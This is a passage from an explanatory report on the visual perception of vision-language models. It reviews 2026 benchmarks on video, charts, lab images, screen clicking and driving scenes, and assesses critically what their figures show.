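Zhang and colleagues attribute ActiveVision's main result to a lack of active observation, meaning that models don't return to a picture to test a guess. Poor encoding of fine curves or confusion between similar objects could also produce many of the same errors. In the maze example, Claude did go back to check, so the problem there seems to lie in reading the picture.

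### Letting the model choose what to watch

Video offers the same opportunity on a larger scale, since the default sampling rate leaves out most of the frames. In September 2026, Google added a processing mode in which some Gemini models choose which parts of a video to load (Doshi and Lučić, 2026, *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*). The model calls an internal tool that returns part of the video as frames, sound or transcript, at a speed the model selects. It can load more parts before answering. In an example from Google's developer guide, the model searches a lecture's transcript for the main topics, then loads frames to check them against the slides.

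Google's announcement covered Gemini 3.7 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google promised up to 88% fewer tokens, 66% lower costs and 7% better quality. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, took the figures for each test from Google's charts. These figures compare Gemini 3.7 Flash in the new mode with the same model sampling one frame per second.

| Test | Accuracy, fixed / chosen (%) | Tokens per question, fixed / chosen |
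|---|---|---|
| Minerva (complex reasoning) | 73.7 / 79.0 | 80,900 / 33,600 |
| 1H-VideoQA (long videos) | 87.5 / 88.5 | 397,600 / 47,700 |
| LVBench (long videos) | 85.1 / 88.6 | 300,300 / 36,000 |

The headline 7% gain and 88% reduction in tokens come from different tests. The gain was on Minerva and is relative, equal to 5.3 points. The reduction was on the long videos, where accuracy rose by 1.0 and 3.5 points. At the default rate of 95 tokens per second of video, the 397,600 tokens on 1H-VideoQA would cover about 70 minutes, and 47,700 would cover about eight. The model answered slightly better with roughly an eighth as much input, which shows that most questions about a long video require only a small part of it.

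Google chose and ran the tests itself, and PPC Land notes that the announcement cites no independent replication. The announcement also gives no speed figures, although several rounds of loading must take longer than one. The only outside figure comes from Ponder, a company with early access. An engineer there said the mode found as many useful moments as Ponder's own system with about 3.5 times fewer input tokens.

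These results don't measure whether the mode helps a model perceive motion. Doshi and Lučić mention finding split-second events and inspecting rapid movement at higher frame rates, but the published scores are for general questions about videos, some of which a model might answer from a transcript. The mode should help with events that fall between two sampled frames, but less where the model already had enough frames, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in REVEAL's test with narrow strips. Google's guide recommends the fixed mode for questions that need precise frames throughout a clip, and following a ball under moving cups is such a question.

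## Performance on documents, scientific images, screens and driving scenes

Researchers drew, edited or selected most of the pictures described so far. VLMs show the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses on the charts, scans, screenshots and photographs that people send them at work. Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5 for Vision* (June 2026) gives results for 67 practical tasks. Claude Fable 5 passed all 14 tasks on understanding objects, 15 of 19 on spatial questions and 7 of 9 on documents, but only 3 of 10 on counting. With only ten counting tasks, its true success rate on counting could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 60%. Claude Fable 5.2 has since done far better on a separate counting test.

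### Weaknesses that the vendors document

The developer guides from Anthropic and OpenAI warn about many of the same weaknesses.

| Picture or question | Claude | GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Approximate, especially for many small objects | Approximate |
| Exact position | Coordinates are approximate | Struggles, for example with chess positions |
| Rotated pictures | May make mistakes | May misread text and images |
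| Small pictures or text | May make mistakes below 200 pixels | Advises enlarging small text |
| Solid, dashed or dotted lines in graphs | No warning | May struggle |
| Spotting AI-generated images | Cannot do it | No warning |
| CT scans | Not designed for them | Not suitable |

Neither guide gives error rates, and the warnings change over time. In 2025, Anthropic warned of likely trouble with analogue clocks and chess positions, but its current guide mentions neither. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* (June 2026) describes a journalist's tests in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 solved many image problems that the best models of the previous year had failed. The journalist still rated their geometric reasoning as about as good as young children's.

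Some eye charts test vision by having patients say which way each symbol points, a task that some vision-language models often get wrong. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested the public versions of four models on charts of 61 symbols each. In fast mode, GPT was right 97.0% of the time, Claude 76.3%, Grok 64.1% and Gemini 43.0%. With longer reasoning, Grok rose to 96.6% and Gemini to 64.4%, while GPT fell to 93.3%.

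The choice of prompt affected scores as much as the choice of model. Through its developer interface, Claude scored 98.6% with a full prompt and 50.1% with a shorter one. The 76.3% above also pools two prompts and is close to the average of these two scores, so it may combine a near-perfect result with a poor one.

### Charts

ChartMuseum, a 2025 benchmark, has 1,162 questions about 928 real charts. People answered 93% of the questions correctly, and 98.2% of those that depend mainly on looking. The best model score rose from about 63% when the benchmark came out to 86% by July 2026, according to *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026).

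These gains may partly reflect familiarity with public questions. The company Mercor added its own material to CharXiv, a popular set of questions about charts from research papers. GPT-5.5 scored 94.6% on the public version and 82.7% on the extended one, and three other leading models dropped by 9 to 11 points. The new questions may be harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had memorised the old ones.

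Garre and colleagues at the data company Surge AI collected 100 charts that professionals use, such as survival curves, contour maps and wind roses. A practitioner wrote each question, and three other experts checked it. In July 2026 the best of 30 model configurations, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning, scored 45.0%. By November, Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a collection of leaderboards, listed Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra at 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.3%.

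These percentages overstate how often models misread professional charts in general, because the team kept a question only if at least one frontier model had failed on it. There is no human score for comparison. The published margins of error are only about one point either way, so they must reflect variation between reruns on the same charts. Using a different set of 100 charts could change a score by up to about 10 points.

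Garre and colleagues found that models usually recognised what a chart showed and chose the right curve, but misjudged where it lay against the axis. In one flow diagram, every model found the largest flow into a sector and missed three thinner ones beside it. When models reasoned for longer, they often kept the misreading and drew conclusions from it. Here too, in images that engineers and doctors use, models were better at semantic recognition than at perceiving low-level features.

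Some failures come instead from gaps in professional knowledge. In one task, models had to find how wide a layer of protective stone should be below a drainage pipe, for a flow smaller than the chart covers. Engineers use the lowest value on the curve in such cases, but many models extended the curve beyond the chart. Other failures come from strict marking. On a growth chart, the official answer for a four-year-old girl's median height is 101.0 cm, and the accepted range is 100 to 101 cm. One model's answer of 101.5 failed, although 100, which is further from the official answer, would have passed.

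### Long documents and diagrams

In a long document, a model also has to find the right chart and connect it with the text. *SynthDocBench* (2026) tested eight models on this. Questions about trends were the easiest, and reading exact values was among the hardest. The most common error was a plausible number that did not appear in the chart. Five models did worst on charts in the middle third of a document, where accuracy was 5 to 18 points lower than near the beginning. This drop must come from trouble finding or using the evidence, since a chart's position in the document does not make it harder to see.

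Models often answer questions about diagrams incorrectly even when they have read the diagram correctly. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), models transcribed the contents of diagrams and answered questions about them. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 144 wrong answers, and in 115 of those cases its transcription was exact. Across all the models and settings, 68% of wrong answers followed an exact transcription. Smaller models transcribed far fewer diagrams correctly, so reading was still the obstacle for them.

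The difference between diagrams and charts explains some of the apparent conflict with Chartography. A model can convert a diagram of boxes and arrows into a complete list of parts, after which only its reasoning can go wrong. A curve between two gridlines can't be listed this way, so the model has to estimate a position. The diagrams were also of the modest size usual in benchmarks, and much larger ones may be harder to transcribe.

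### Scientific and medical images

*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 161 tasks from life sciences laboratory work, such as comparing bands on a gel, counting cells and reading a map of a circular DNA molecule. Relevant experts wrote the tasks, and other experts answered them independently. Without tools, the best models scored 26.5%. With tools for cropping, measuring and running code, most models scored far higher.

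| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4 | 65.8 | 139-fold |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9 | 64.2 | 28-fold |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5 | 60.7 | 432-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5 | 49.1 | 40-fold |
| Grok 4.6 | 20.5 | 45.8 | 37-fold |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8 | 7.0 | 10-fold |

The size of these gains suggests that the models already had much of the biological knowledge they needed but misread the images. Lau and colleagues also had a language model classify the errors, and it attributed 83% to 93% of them, depending on the model, to misreading the image. These include errors from misunderstanding the conventions of a plot or tree, which is partly a matter of knowledge. Excluding that category lowers GPT-5.6 Sol's share from 86% to 72%.

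Lau and colleagues say trained scientists find these tasks straightforward, but they report no human accuracy score. They kept a task only when the experts agreed on the answer, either immediately or after discussion, so a score for those experts would mean little. The experts took 16 minutes per task on average, including time to write a justification. At least one answer depends on a software measurement, which found one protein band 5% stronger than another. The answer key therefore ranks that band higher, but few people could see the difference, and four of ten models called the bands equal.

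The models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When Lau and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, answers rated 4 or 5 were right at most 30% of the time.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (November 2026) tested newer models, with access to tools, on the same 161 tasks. Each model tried every task three times, and a task counted only if all three answers were correct. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 103 tasks (64%), and GPT-6 Astra solved 101. The models that Lau and colleagues tested without tools all scored below 17% under the same rule, but those models were also older.

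GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of them on every run and Kimi only 45%. A scientist who ran Kimi once on a task it can solve would therefore face a substantial risk of a wrong answer that a second run might have corrected.

Inspecting an image more often did not always help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls. In one task, the model must give the molecular weight of a faint protein spot marked by an arrow and the number 22. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture once and answered correctly in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the spot against the scale and answered correctly in 18 turns. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns, viewed 20 images and gave the wrong range. Artificial Analysis suggests that Grok had measured the printed number instead of the spot.

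These are laboratory images, so the results provide little evidence of how well models would do a radiologist's work. Tests on medical scans have another problem, because a text-only model beat radiologists on questions about chest X-rays without seeing the X-rays.

### Clicking on a screen

A model that operates a computer looks at a screenshot and returns the coordinates to click. If the screenshot has been shrunk, Claude gives the coordinates in pixels of the reduced picture, and the developer's software has to convert them to screen coordinates. On a 4K screen under the standard tier, each pixel in the reduced picture covers about 2.6 pixels of the screen. If a button lies 2,900 pixels from the left edge, Claude should return 1,100, and software that skips the conversion will click in the left third of the screen. The reduction also magnifies small errors. If Claude misses the centre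 of a 20-pixel icon by 4 pixels in the reduced picture, the click lands more than 10 pixels off on the screen, outside the icon. To prevent silent mistakes, Anthropic rejects oversized screenshots from its computer-use tool instead of shrinking them.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro with tools. At that accuracy, a task needing ten correct clicks in a row would succeed only 27% of the time if the errors were independent. Models do much better in September-generation tests of whole tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes. An agent sees the result of each click and can try again, and many everyday controls are easier to hit than those in ScreenSpot-Pro. A failed task also doesn't show that the model clicked in the wrong place, because it may have planned badly or misunderstood the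 request.

### Driving scenes in poor conditions

In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) altered street photographs to imitate the darkness, movement and obstructions that a car's camera has to cope with, at three strengths each. They tested the VLM Qwen2-VL, along with CLIP and SigLIP, which only rank labels from a list. The table shows how often each model left out at least one safety-critical kind of object in the scene, such as pedestrians or traffic signs.

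| Model | Original photograph (%) | Darkest (%) | Strongest blur (%) | A quarter of the picture covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 94 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| SigLIP | 92 | 86 | 86 | 78 |
| Qwen2-VL | 72 | 70 | 86 | 78 |

Cheng and Li conclude that moderate damage to the picture causes severe failures, but their figures show that the models already did badly on undamaged pictures. CLIP and SigLIP left out fewer objects when a black rectangle hid part of the street. As expected, blur made all three models name more objects that weren't there, though the effect was modest. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 photographs per condition, too few to detect small changes.

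The scoring of the question about whether it was safe to drive forward has a different flaw. Qwen2-VL was marked wrong on every original photograph, but only 4% of its replies contained a readable yes or no, and the rest were counted as errors. The study's one example from a GPT model looks better. The model recognised people crossing in nine versions of a scene and advised against driving. In the tenth, which was the most heavily obstructed, it said it was uncertain, a sensible reply when the road can't be seen.

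### Seeing several cars and naming one

A model can see everything it needs in an image and still give a poor answer. *Seeing Is Not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs with several cars. It counted an answer as correct if it listed the possibilities or asked which car the user meant. The table shows how often models gave a single answer instead.

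| Model | Plain question (%) | Told to list candidates first (%) | Candidates marked, with steps for deciding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.5 | 54.7 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.8 | 48.9 | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 99.0 | 62.0 | 12.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 100 | 85.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |

Marking the candidates on the picture without giving the models the steps left four of the five at 89% or more, so these four needed a rule for using what they saw. Dai and colleagues call this a process failure. The label is a little harsh for the plain question, since a person might also describe only the nearest car, and the study tested no people. Such an answer is worse for a blind user, who can't tell from it that there are other cars.

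VPAC-Bench tests whether models can tell which stage an activity has reached, for example whether a tool has touched an object yet. Five models averaged 26.3% accuracy on changes to an object's physical state. Narrowing the choice to the two most plausible stages raised the average to 55.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Adding an explanation of what to look for raised it to 76.7%. The models could therefore use the evidence when someone pointed them to it. This part of the study didn't test whether they had noticed it beforehand, and a human annotator had to supply the correct pair of stages. Two annotators agreed on 86% of the labels in a sample, so some of the stages are open to dispute.

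### Error rates in everyday use

These percentages don't measure how often a VLM will misread the pictures users send. Benchmarks overstate the error rate in ordinary use because their questions are screened for difficulty. Records of real requests would understate it, because people stop asking for things that don't work. Suppose a model reads 95% of receipts and 40% of dials correctly. If users send 100 of each, it gets 67.5% right. If they notice that it often misreads dials and send 190 receipts and 10 dials instead, the same model gets 92% right.

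Users can adapt like this only if they notice the mistakes. Someone who photographs a thermostat can glance at it and see that the answer is wrong. A blind user asking the same question usually can't, and neither can an analyst who sends 5,000 charts overnight.
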